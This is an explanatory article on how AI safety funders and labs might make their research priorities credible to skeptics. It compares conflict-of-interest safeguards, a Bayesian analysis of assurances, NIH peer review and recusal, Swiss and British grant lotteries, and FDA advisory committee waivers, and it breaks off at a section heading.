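# Making AI safety research priorities credible to skeptical outsiders

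## Why outsiders doubt AI safety organizations' research priorities

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The field includes alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities) and governance (the rules that companies and governments set). No organization has the money, staff and computing power to pursue all of it fully, so each has to choose which questions come first. This choice is called research prioritization, or agenda choice, and it is separate from how well researchers carry out their studies. For example, a company can run a careful, honest experiment on a question it picked because no answer could hurt the company.

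Critics say that the people who choose AI safety research priorities tend to benefit from their choices. Funders, journals, regulators and companies have tried various ways to show that they choose impartially, some much easier to fake than others.

### Who chooses

The large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ their own safety teams and decide what those teams work on. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside the companies. According to the best guesses in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than 70% of the total for all the funders listed. Nonprofits do much of the research, usually with outside funding. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy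 between 2021 and 2023.

Governments are newer funders of AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put together £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 grants. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of 323 events in the field's history, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That looks doubtful, because its annual totals for donors stop at 2024, and Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million for 2025 alone exceeds the roughly $340 million that the database lists from governments across all years.

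The boundaries between these groups are blurry. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and according to the *Bulletin*, it is giving $250 million to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI says one of its cofounders will lead the program, which will cover biosecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, changed the agenda of its Safeguarded AI program in 2025. One strand of the program was building a mathematical toolkit for checking what AI systems will do, and another was building machine learning systems to use that toolkit. In June 2025 a tender notice, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), listed a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead the next phase of the machine learning strand. Five months later, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded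 AI pivot* (2025) that it would broaden the toolkit instead of investing in specialized AI systems. Its stated reason was that mainstream AI had improved faster than expected. An outsider reading the announcement has no way to tell whether that was the whole reason.

A skeptical outsider is someone who does not already trust the organization and cannot see its internal discussions. The skeptic suspects that the research agenda is self-serving, meaning that whoever chose it did so because it benefits their finances, reputation, friends or prior beliefs, whether or not they are aware of it. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a decision, or that a reasonable observer would think could bias it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing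 had at least one company-affiliated author, but notes that having a conflict of interest does not mean acting on it.

### What the critics suspect

Some outsiders suspect that AI companies favor safety research that helps them sell products. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products. Ellen adds that a visible safety effort helps companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and market to customers, and calls this safety-washing. The charge is hard to settle because the same work can count as both safety research and product development. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer, came out of alignment research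 and is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, replied to Ellen that jobs at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people who want to reduce the risks.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that research can become a reason to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s responded to proposed rules by asking for more evidence first, and Casper and colleagues see the same request in debates about AI. They point to an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had cofounded AI firms. A note later added to the article acknowledged that there were unlisted affiliations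 but did not name them. Casper and colleagues want early regulation that forces evidence into the open, not less research, and they warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

Philanthropic funders also face the complaint that they back friends and people who already agree with them. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes critics who say that AI safety has become ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders because of its ties to three overlapping movements: effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning). The funding arrangements do little to ease this concern. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He, the Coefficient Giving donor Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term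 Future Fund also all put money into Lightcone Commons, a newer funder that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. None of this is improper, but outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from a closed circle. Some donors also have stakes in Anthropic, which raises concerns about their financial interests.

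Critics also complain that attention to extreme risks, such as human extinction, crowds out work on harm that is happening now. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology for the neglect of misinformation, medical errors and addictive products. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, though technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than others did. The survey drew mainly on one conference's attendees, and 71% of respondents were academics, so it is weak evidence of opinion inside companies.

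Some critics go further and see talk of future catastrophe as a route to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. In a comment under the same essay, Ellen guesses that AI companies lobby to shift regulators' attention to hypothetical future problems, or to impose compliance costs that small competitors cannot afford. Ellen says one should expect this of technology companies in general, but gives no specific evidence.

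These critics want different research agendas. Strauss and colleagues think speculative dangers already get too much attention. Casper and colleagues think that acting only on existing evidence would neglect unprecedented dangers. Ellen would prefer that safety researchers not work at the leading companies at all. So a rule that keeps company money away from grant decisions might satisfy someone who worries about products, but not someone who thinks the problem is that the grantmakers all have the same intellectual influences. Adding experts on present harms to a panel could reassure Bo and colleagues without addressing Casper and colleagues' question about regulatory delay.

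### Evidence that money moves the questions

Funding can change what researchers study without anyone being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds sincere scientists whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more, get promoted and train students. Companies can also fund sound research on causes of a problem other than their own products. Coca-Cola funded work on obesity and sedentary living, and technology companies have supported studies of how users behave rather than how the products work.

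Health research has the longest record of sponsors influencing what gets studied. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* is a scoping review, which maps existing studies without pooling their results, led by Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney. Her team searched three databases up to September 2017 and found 36 articles, 19 of which showed industry favoring research on products that companies can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri gives the examples of medical companies funding work on drugs and devices, and food companies funding work on single nutrients rather than whole diets. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a separate study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40% of projects with food industry sponsors dealt with lack of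 exercise and 10% with highly processed food.

The figure of 19 out of 36 counts articles, though, so it doesn't measure how often sponsors distort agendas. The wider literature is also split. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides of the question and notes that many share a flaw, because they rely on asking researchers, who may not notice what is influencing them.

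The most direct evidence about AI safety itself comes from Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% against 12%. But company work concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while ethics and bias research was far more prominent at the universities. A keyword search for high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI matched 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

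The gap of two percentage points is small, and it is less informative than the fact that both groups mostly ignore these topics. The table breaks these figures down, using counts from Strauss and colleagues that are adjusted for each institution's share of the authors. The percentages are based on their totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
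|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies are well behind on medicine and misinformation but clearly ahead on accuracy, a problem that paying customers notice. This fits the suspicion about products. On persuasion and addiction, which companies might be expected to avoid, the shares are about equal, though the counts are tiny. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and the dataset left out system cards, in which companies describe how they tested a new model, so the results probably miss some relevant company work.

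Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences for industry funding, rather than looking at authors' employers. The share of papers with such funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Of these papers' citations, 77% went to the ten fields they cited most, against 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for papers with none, so their range of subjects is slightly narrower. Gnewuch and Ruas stress that industry-funded papers favor citing one another, but their figures show an even stronger preference within each of the other two groups. The data end in 2022 and have no category for safety, so they are evidence about AI research in general.

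Counts like these establish a pattern but don't explain it. Companies may publish on alignment because it sells, because they have unreleased models to test and universities do not, or because their staff believe alignment matters most. Universities' choice of topics may likewise reflect what is nearby, such as a medical school. A paper may be missing because nobody studied the question, or because a company studied it, disliked the answer and kept it private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give several examples of the latter from Meta. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better test, comparing individual researchers' work before and after they join a company. Even that would show only whether their topics changed, not whether they chose the new ones for the money, the data or the colleagues.

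### Why assurances prove little

If counting papers cannot settle the matter, an organization can try adopting a visible safeguard. These are the common ones, along with the waiver, an exception to one of them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Making a conflict of interest known while the person still takes part in the decision |
| Recusal | Withdrawal of a conflicted person from a decision |
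| Waiver | Formal permission for a conflicted person to take part because the decision needs their expertise |
| External panel | A group from outside the organization that advises on a choice or makes it |
| Firewall | A rule or structure that keeps whoever supplies the money from influencing who or what receives it |
| Preregistration | A public, dated record of a plan, made before anyone knows the results or decisions |
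| Published rationale | A public statement of why an organization made a choice, specific enough for others to criticize |
| Partial lottery | Random selection among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough to fund |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside assessor with access like an employee's inside an AI company (people dispute how independent such assessors are) |

How far should any of these move a skeptic? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an answer. In its odds form it reads:

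posterior odds = prior odds × P(mechanism | impartial) / P(mechanism | self-serving)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior and posterior odds are the skeptic's odds that the organization is impartial, before and after seeing the safeguard. The fraction is the probability that an impartial organization would adopt the safeguard divided by the probability that a self-serving one would.

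Suppose, using invented figures, that a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a funder chooses impartially, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The funder then publishes a page disclosing its conflicts of interest. The skeptic thinks 90% of impartial funders would do this, and 60% of self-serving ones. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 90 / 60, or 1.5, to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. If the funder had instead set up a binding firewall between its donors and its grant decisions, the skeptic would have learned more. Only 50% of impartial funders would do that, but only 5% of self-serving ones would, so the odds would rise by a factor of 10 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%.

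The firewall is persuasive, even though fewer impartial funders would adopt it, because self-serving funders would rarely do so. With disclosure, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. On the same invented figures, 40% of self-serving funders would lack a disclosure page, compared with 10% of impartial ones, so the lack of one lowers the probability that a funder is impartial from 20% to about 6%. Disclosure is therefore worth having, even though it is unlikely to earn a funder much credit.

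Skeptics will also disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks the real bias comes from the grantmakers' shared beliefs may judge that a funder with that bias would set up a donor firewall just as readily as a funder without it. For this person the ratio is 1, so the firewall doesn't change their estimate. A skeptic who starts at 2% instead of 20% ends up at about 17% after the same firewall, rather than 71%.

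Four questions about any mechanism follow from the formula.

1. Which choice does it cover? A rule that grantmakers must step aside when a friend applies says nothing about why the funder prefers interpretability to misinformation in the first place. The ratio has to be about the decision that the skeptic actually doubts.
2. Can an outsider check that the organization followed it? Often the only thing a skeptic sees is an announcement, and a self-serving funder can announce a firewall as easily as anyone else. Without some way to check, the 5% in the example climbs toward 50% and the ratio falls toward 1.
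3. What would it cost a self-serving organization to imitate? A disclosure page costs somebody an afternoon. A real firewall costs the donor control over the money, which is the thing a self-serving donor would most want to keep.
4. Who can cancel it? If the organization can drop the mechanism on the day it starts to hurt, adopting it was cheap all along.

ARIA's announcement answers the first question well, because it gives a reason for a specific choice between two strands of work, but it answers the others less well. Outsiders can see where the money goes next and compare the stated reason with what they know about AI progress, but they cannot check that this reason was why ARIA made the decision. An agency with worse motives could have published the same announcement, and ARIA remains free to change course again.

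A funder can be impartial and still choose the wrong research. A partial lottery favors nobody, but it is no better than chance at finding the best proposal in the pool. Conversely, a company with an obvious commercial motive may still be funding the research that matters most. The skeptic who has reached 71% therefore has grounds to think that the funder is choosing fairly, but still has to ask whether it is choosing the right research.

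## Expert panels, recusal and lotteries at public science funders

Public science funders have faced suspicions like these for decades. They award taxpayers' money on the advice of scientists, who may be friends, former students or rivals of the applicants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, relies on panels of outside scientists and sends members with close ties to an applicant out of the room. Some other funders choose by lottery among proposals that their experts cannot rank.

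### One application's path through the NIH

The NIH receives more than 80,000 grant applications a year, according to 27 UNIHTED's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, a guide by a group critical of recent changes at the agency. Staff send applications to study sections, which are panels of scientists who review proposals in one area. An NIH employee called a scientific review officer recruits the members and runs the meeting. Review officers usually have a research background but do not score applications, as NIH staff explained in a 2023 talk. Most reviewers come from universities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, government employees can make up no more than a quarter of a panel, so the NIH cannot fill panels with its own staff.

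Before the meeting, reviewers declare their ties to the applicants, and the review officer decides how to handle each one. The table lists the main NIH rules for grants, taken from guidance updated in November 2026.

| Reviewer's tie | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Has a major role in the application, would gain money directly from the grant, or sits on an NIH advisory council | Cannot serve on the panel |
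| Works at the same institution as a leading member of the project | Leaves the room |
| Has an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000 | Leaves the room |
| Collaborated, published or sought a grant with a leading member in the past 3 years | Leaves the room |
| Was a leading member's adviser or trainee in the past 10 years | Leaves the room |
| Wrote a letter supporting the application | Leaves the room |
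| Works in the same scientific area, or belongs to the same research network | Usually stays |

A reviewer who has to leave the room while the panel discusses an application also cannot read or score it, but can still judge the others. If a standing member of the panel applies for a grant, a different panel reviews the application.

Nearly all of these ties would bias a reviewer in the applicant's favor. The list does not mention rivalry, although a reviewer who doubts their own objectivity is supposed to tell the review officer. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, has stricter rules. Its *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) also require reviewers to withdraw if they compete professionally with the applicant, and treat close collaboration on a publication as a conflict for five years instead of three.

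At the NIH, three panel members usually read each application closely and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses only the more promising applications. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post by a researcher who has served on a panel, reports that about the top third were discussed in the last three rounds. The middle third got a new label, "Not Discussed, but Competitive", which was supposed to encourage staff to consider funding them anyway.

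After the discussion, every member without a conflict scores the application, and the NIH multiplies the average by ten. If half the panel gives the biologist a 2 and the other half a 3, her score is 25. For most research grants, the agency turns this into a percentile by comparing it with the panel's other recent scores. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of the others.

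A council of scientists and lay people then reviews the panel's work. US law requires both levels of review, as NIH explained on a page archived in 2008. But the director of the relevant institute (here, the one for heart disease) makes the award, with advice from program officers, the staff who manage each area of research.

The biologist receives her score and unsigned critiques. The public can see who served on the panel and which projects won, but not the scores or the rejected applications. Review officers are not allowed to tell applicants whether a particular reviewer had to leave the room. Myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME) is a chronic illness that leaves many patients exhausted. Before a panel met to judge ME proposals, Jennie Spotila, who writes for people with the disease, complained that patients would never learn whether any of the ME experts had stepped out. An outsider can therefore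 read the recusal rules but has to trust that the NIH applies them. Outsiders have to trust AI safety grantmakers in the same way when they say they step aside if a friend applies.

### What related reviewers know

Danielle Li, an economist, used NIH records to test whether stricter recusal would improve grant review. Reviewers might give high scores to proposals close to their own work because they like their own field, or because they recognize good proposals in it that other people would miss. High scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

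In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Good scientists get cited more, so comparing cited applicants with uncited ones would have been misleading. Li instead compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, some by permanent panel members, who serve for years and have more influence, and others by temporary members. The paper's appendix shows that these groups of applicants are statistically similar in quality. If those cited by permanent members still do better, the likely reason is that their supporters have more say.

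Li measured the quality of a proposal by the citations that the research later received, which the panel could not have known. Many applicants do some of the proposed work anyway, so she could estimate this for rejected applications too. In simplified form, her test was:

chance of funding = a + b × ties + c × quality + d × (ties × quality)

Here "ties" is the number of permanent members related to the applicant, and the comparison is between applicants with the same total number of related reviewers. If b is positive, ties help an application regardless of its quality, which is bias. If d is positive, funding follows quality more closely when a related permanent member is present, which is expertise.

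Li found both bias and expertise. The bias was small. One more related permanent member raised an application's chance of funding by a few percent, for example from 20% to a little under 21%. The gain from expertise was slightly larger than the loss from bias, so barring related reviewers would make panels fairer but might slightly worsen the research the NIH funds. The US drug regulator faces the same trade-off when it picks expert advisers. But Li studied intellectual ties, which the NIH already allows, so the study gives no reason to stop excluding employers and recent coauthors.

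Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a closed circle of scientists can cite one another as well as fund one another. Data on applications will miss most of the harm done when perceived favoritism discourages people. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Li worried that a clubby field might put off students from minorities or rural institutions, who would then never apply. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* quotes her making a similar point about scientists who expect a biased panel and so put less work into their research and applications.

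### How far reviewers agree

Recusal also doesn't reduce the luck involved in which reviewer an application gets. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. Individual reviewers gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but they had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

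Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but it did not bring different panels into agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the team's results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers' scores was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between panels.

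The finding of zero agreement probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. As Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out, the applications in the experiment were all strong ones, and agreement looks lower when there is less to disagree about. The usual measure is:

reliability = variation in quality / (variation in quality + variation from disagreement)

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewer disagreement contributes 2 units of variation. If quality varies by 1 unit across all applications, reliability is 1 / 3, or 0.33. If quality varies by only 0.1 units among the best applications, reliability for that group falls to 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers are just as good.

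Agreement about merit was still low in an experiment with a wider sample, in which 412 scientists judged 48 NIH applications, half of them previously rejected. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, against a common standard of 0.75. Earlier studies that it cites put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. At those levels, reaching 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would barely help, because stable differences in harshness explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement.

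Reviewers can therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones to some degree, but they cannot reliably rank the strong ones. The funding cutoff often falls among these strong proposals.

### Drawing lots

A partial lottery replaces the last and least reliable part of the ranking with chance. The Swiss funder uses one only to break ties. Its procedure, set out in SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* and its guidelines, usually goes like this:

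1. At least two outside experts review a proposal, and then two members of the evaluation panel write independent recommendations.
2. The panel discusses it, and each member gives it a grade from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. Nobody sees the others' grades until everyone has voted.
3. A statistical model ranks the proposals. It adjusts for members who grade harshly and for those who missed a vote because of a conflict of interest.
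4. A separate committee draws a funding line, based on the ranking and the budget. If the line cuts through a group of proposals that the model cannot separate, the committee can draw lots among them or fund none of them.

The model developed by Heyard and colleagues (2021) gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. Suppose there is money for 25 proposals, 22 are clearly above the funding line, and eight have ranges that cross it. The committee would fund the 22 and choose three of the eight by lot. Few proposals reach this stage. When the funder extended the method to all its programs in March 2021, it used lots to rank 9 of 278 proposals, according to *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021).

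For that draw, staff wrote numbers on slips of paper, sealed them in opaque capsules and put them in a bowl, and an official pulled them out one at a time. Anyone watching could follow it, but people who were not there had to take the official's word. A funder could remove the need for trust by publishing a numbered list of the tied proposals in advance and using a public random number, such as a national lottery result, to pick the winners. The option of funding nobody also leaves some room for favoritism, since the committee could use it against a group it disliked.

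Rejected Swiss applicants receive written reasons and can appeal to a federal court within 30 days. The funder stopped letting applicants suggest their own reviewers after finding that those reviewers were four times as likely to give favorable feedback as the ones it chose.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. In 2022 it began a trial of a lottery for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. Its Fellows check whether each proposal is good enough, and every proposal that passes goes into the draw. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* lists the criteria: the quality and interest of the proposal, the applicant's record, the methods, the timetable and the costs. Applicants who fail the check can learn which criteria they did not meet, and those who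 pass but are not drawn learn that they lost by chance. The document does not explain how the Academy runs the draw or state whether anyone from outside checks it.

About 60% of applications pass the quality check. Applicants who pass but lose the lottery can resubmit the same proposal once, but it has to pass the check again, and the Academy warns that it might not. Even a pass-or-fail decision on quality depends partly on who assesses the proposal.

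The results in the table come from the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest round |
| Asian or Asian British applicants | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British winners | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British applicants | 3% | 4% |
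| Black or Black British winners | 2% | 3% |
| Winners who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

Asian researchers won more grants mainly because more of them applied. Their share of awards was about 0.85 times their share of applications before the trial and 0.89 times afterward. Figures that the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, gave earlier suggest a larger effect on selection. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35%, while their share of winners rose from 19% to 34%, almost closing the gap. The two sets of figures cover different groups and periods, so they do not necessarily conflict. Shah also said that the lottery's "signalling effect" had changed who applied, which he had not expected.

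That is the best evidence here that a mechanism can win over skeptical outsiders, because people who had thought the Academy was not for them decided that applying was now worth the time. But there are less flattering explanations. The Academy says the new process takes applicants less time, and scholars with merely adequate proposals may have noticed that their odds had improved. The trial also had no comparison group. The Academy has asked two outside academics, Philip Clarke and Adrian Barnett, to evaluate it, but Barnett had publicly applauded the Swiss lottery before the trial began, and a skeptic might have preferred someone with no stated view.

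### Do lotteries throw away information?

The main objection is that a draw ignores what reviewers know. Johan Bollen, who studies complex systems at Indiana University, said of the Swiss scheme that random selection "goes against the spirit of scientific peer review". Philosophers of science made a more specific argument in Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026), according to a Chinese-language summary, 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026). They argued that a project's value depends on the methods it builds on and the existing questions it answers, which experts can take into account but a draw cannot.

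There is evidence that reviewers' scores help predict how productive a grant will be. *Does peer review choose the best science?* found that funded NIH grants with better scores went on to produce more papers and citations, even after allowing for the applicants' past records. A reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked only at grants in the best 20 percentiles and found that the scores were a poor guide to which would do well. Both findings can be right, because it is easier to distinguish a grant at the 5th percentile from one at the 40th than from one at the 10th.

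This argument is a good defense of the Swiss rule, which uses chance only where the panel's own votes do not support a ranking, but a weaker defense of the British one. When 60% of applications go into the same draw, some are surely better than others, and reviewers could have picked out at least a few of the best. The risk of rejecting those applications may be acceptable for grants of £10,000, because the draw saves reviewers' time. It would be harder to accept for a large grant that only one or two teams could carry out well.

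### What happens when panels only advise

NIH panels have never had the power to award grants. For a long time this mattered less because officials mostly followed the panels' rankings, but recent changes have weakened that habit.

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that gave political appointees a larger role in grant decisions across the federal government. Appointees or their delegates now review the announcements that invite scientists to apply, and review grants before agencies award them. Agencies can still use peer review, but appointees must use their own judgment and not routinely defer to the reviewers. Where applicable, grants must advance the president's policy priorities.

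In 2026 the NIH proposed hiding panels' scores and percentiles from the program officers who help choose grants. According to DrugMonkey, the stated aim was to make the officers consider the science more fully instead of relying on rankings. Many scientists objected. The share of applications that won funding had fallen from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year. The NIH had previously funded nearly everything down to roughly the 9th percentile, but that cutoff moved to the 4th, and many applications that scored between the two got nothing.

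None of this shows that appointees overruled panels on particular grants. DrugMonkey attributes much of the fall to the NIH paying for several years of a project at once, which leaves less money for new ones. In *The Quiet Attack On Science*, 27 UNIHTED, which is campaigning against these changes, accuses the administration of delaying or canceling meetings of panels and councils. But outsiders can no longer tell why an application failed. If the biologist's application reaches the 6th percentile and is rejected, the cause might be a tight budget, a program officer's scientific judgment or an appointee's politics. When officials funded nearly every application that scored better than a known cutoff, she could have ruled out the last two.

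Defenders of the changes could fairly point out that if reviewers cannot tell the 4th percentile from the 9th, officials lose little by ignoring the difference. An elected government also has some claim to decide what public money is for. But the same lack of precision is the argument for a lottery. The Swiss respond to it by drawing lots, while the American changes let officials who answer to the president choose. A board must approve the Swiss committee's decisions, but it only checks that the committee followed the formal, budgetary and legal rules.

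The American panels looked like a strong safeguard mainly because officials chose to follow their rankings. Congress had required the NIH to hold reviews but had not required anyone to follow the results, so one president could tell officials to stop deferring to them. An external panel is much better evidence of impartiality if the funder must accept its choices, or at least publicly explain any decision to reject them.

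### Who sets the topics

Even a binding panel or a perfectly fair draw selects proposals only after somebody has decided what kind to invite. Spotila described the money that the ME panel was about to judge as the largest single investment in research on the disease in a decade. The panel could influence which teams received it, but had no say on whether ME should have had ten times as much or had been neglected for years. The executive order reaches further than a change to panels alone would have, because it also covers the announcements, where agencies set the topics.

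The NIH does not treat working in the same scientific area as a conflict of interest, which is sensible when every applicant works in that area too. But a panel of specialists would be a poor choice for deciding whether its own area deserves more money than another, because every member stands to gain from the same answer.

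## Conflicts of interest on US drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new medicines, and it often asks panels of outside scientists for advice. Its main worry about these panels is financial ties, because the doctors who know most about a drug may have worked for the company that makes it, or for a rival. The FDA excludes some of these doctors and makes exceptions for others, but it publishes its reasons for only some of the exceptions. Members vote in public, so researchers can check whether those with financial ties vote differently.

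### How the committees work

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. They do not see every drug. In 2001 the FDA consulted a committee before only 21% of its approvals of new drugs, as *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* notes. A meeting usually goes like this:

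1. FDA staff choose the topic and invite members with the right expertise. Each member fills in a confidential form about investments, grants, consulting and other ties, including those of a spouse or dependent child.
2. Ethics staff look for financial conflicts. They also look for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone at the company. A member with either problem has to withdraw unless the FDA makes an exception.
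3. The FDA can grant a waiver for a financial conflict if the member's expertise matters more than the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting.
4. FDA staff and the company write briefing documents that set out the evidence as each of them sees it, and the agency posts these online.
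5. At the meeting, both sides present their case, members of the public speak, and the committee votes on the FDA's questions, such as whether to approve the drug. A transcript follows within 90 days.
6. The FDA makes the decision. It considers the vote but does not have to follow it.

A public vote still puts some pressure on the FDA, because officials who overrule it have to explain why. In a panel discussion that AJMC covered, one argument for the committees was that even when the FDA ignores their advice, they are valuable for "forcing the agency to make its reasoning plain".

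The FDA granted a typical waiver in January 2025 for a meeting about an injection for leg pain. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency said it needed the member's expertise and the stock was less than 5% of their investments outside real estate.

The table gives GAO's counts for drug committees from June 2018. The opioid figures run to May 2025 and the others to September 2024.

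| Committees | Meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Others | 81 | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

Outsiders can see more about conflicts of interest on FDA advisory committees than at the National Institutes of Health, which does not tell applicants whether a particular reviewer left the room. But they cannot see how the FDA decides what counts as a financial conflict. The agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. A 2012 law requires it to issue guidance, and the health department has agreed to do so. FDA officials also told the Government Accountability Office that they rely on members' own disclosures and do not check other sources.

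The FDA does not publish the exceptions it makes for appearance issues either, and officials say that federal ethics rules generally forbid publishing them. It grants such exceptions at 27% of meetings, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). Kanter and Mankowitz studied the committee members who represent patients and consumers, at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The representatives often did not mention their links to these groups. The FDA may have known about the links and made exceptions, or it may not have known, since the relevant part of the disclosure form takes up about 2% of the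 form and does not mention advocacy groups.

Members of the public who speak at the meetings do not have to disclose anything, though most do. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, found that speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in the drug's favor. The evidence on committee members, who do the voting, was mixed.

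### One tie or several

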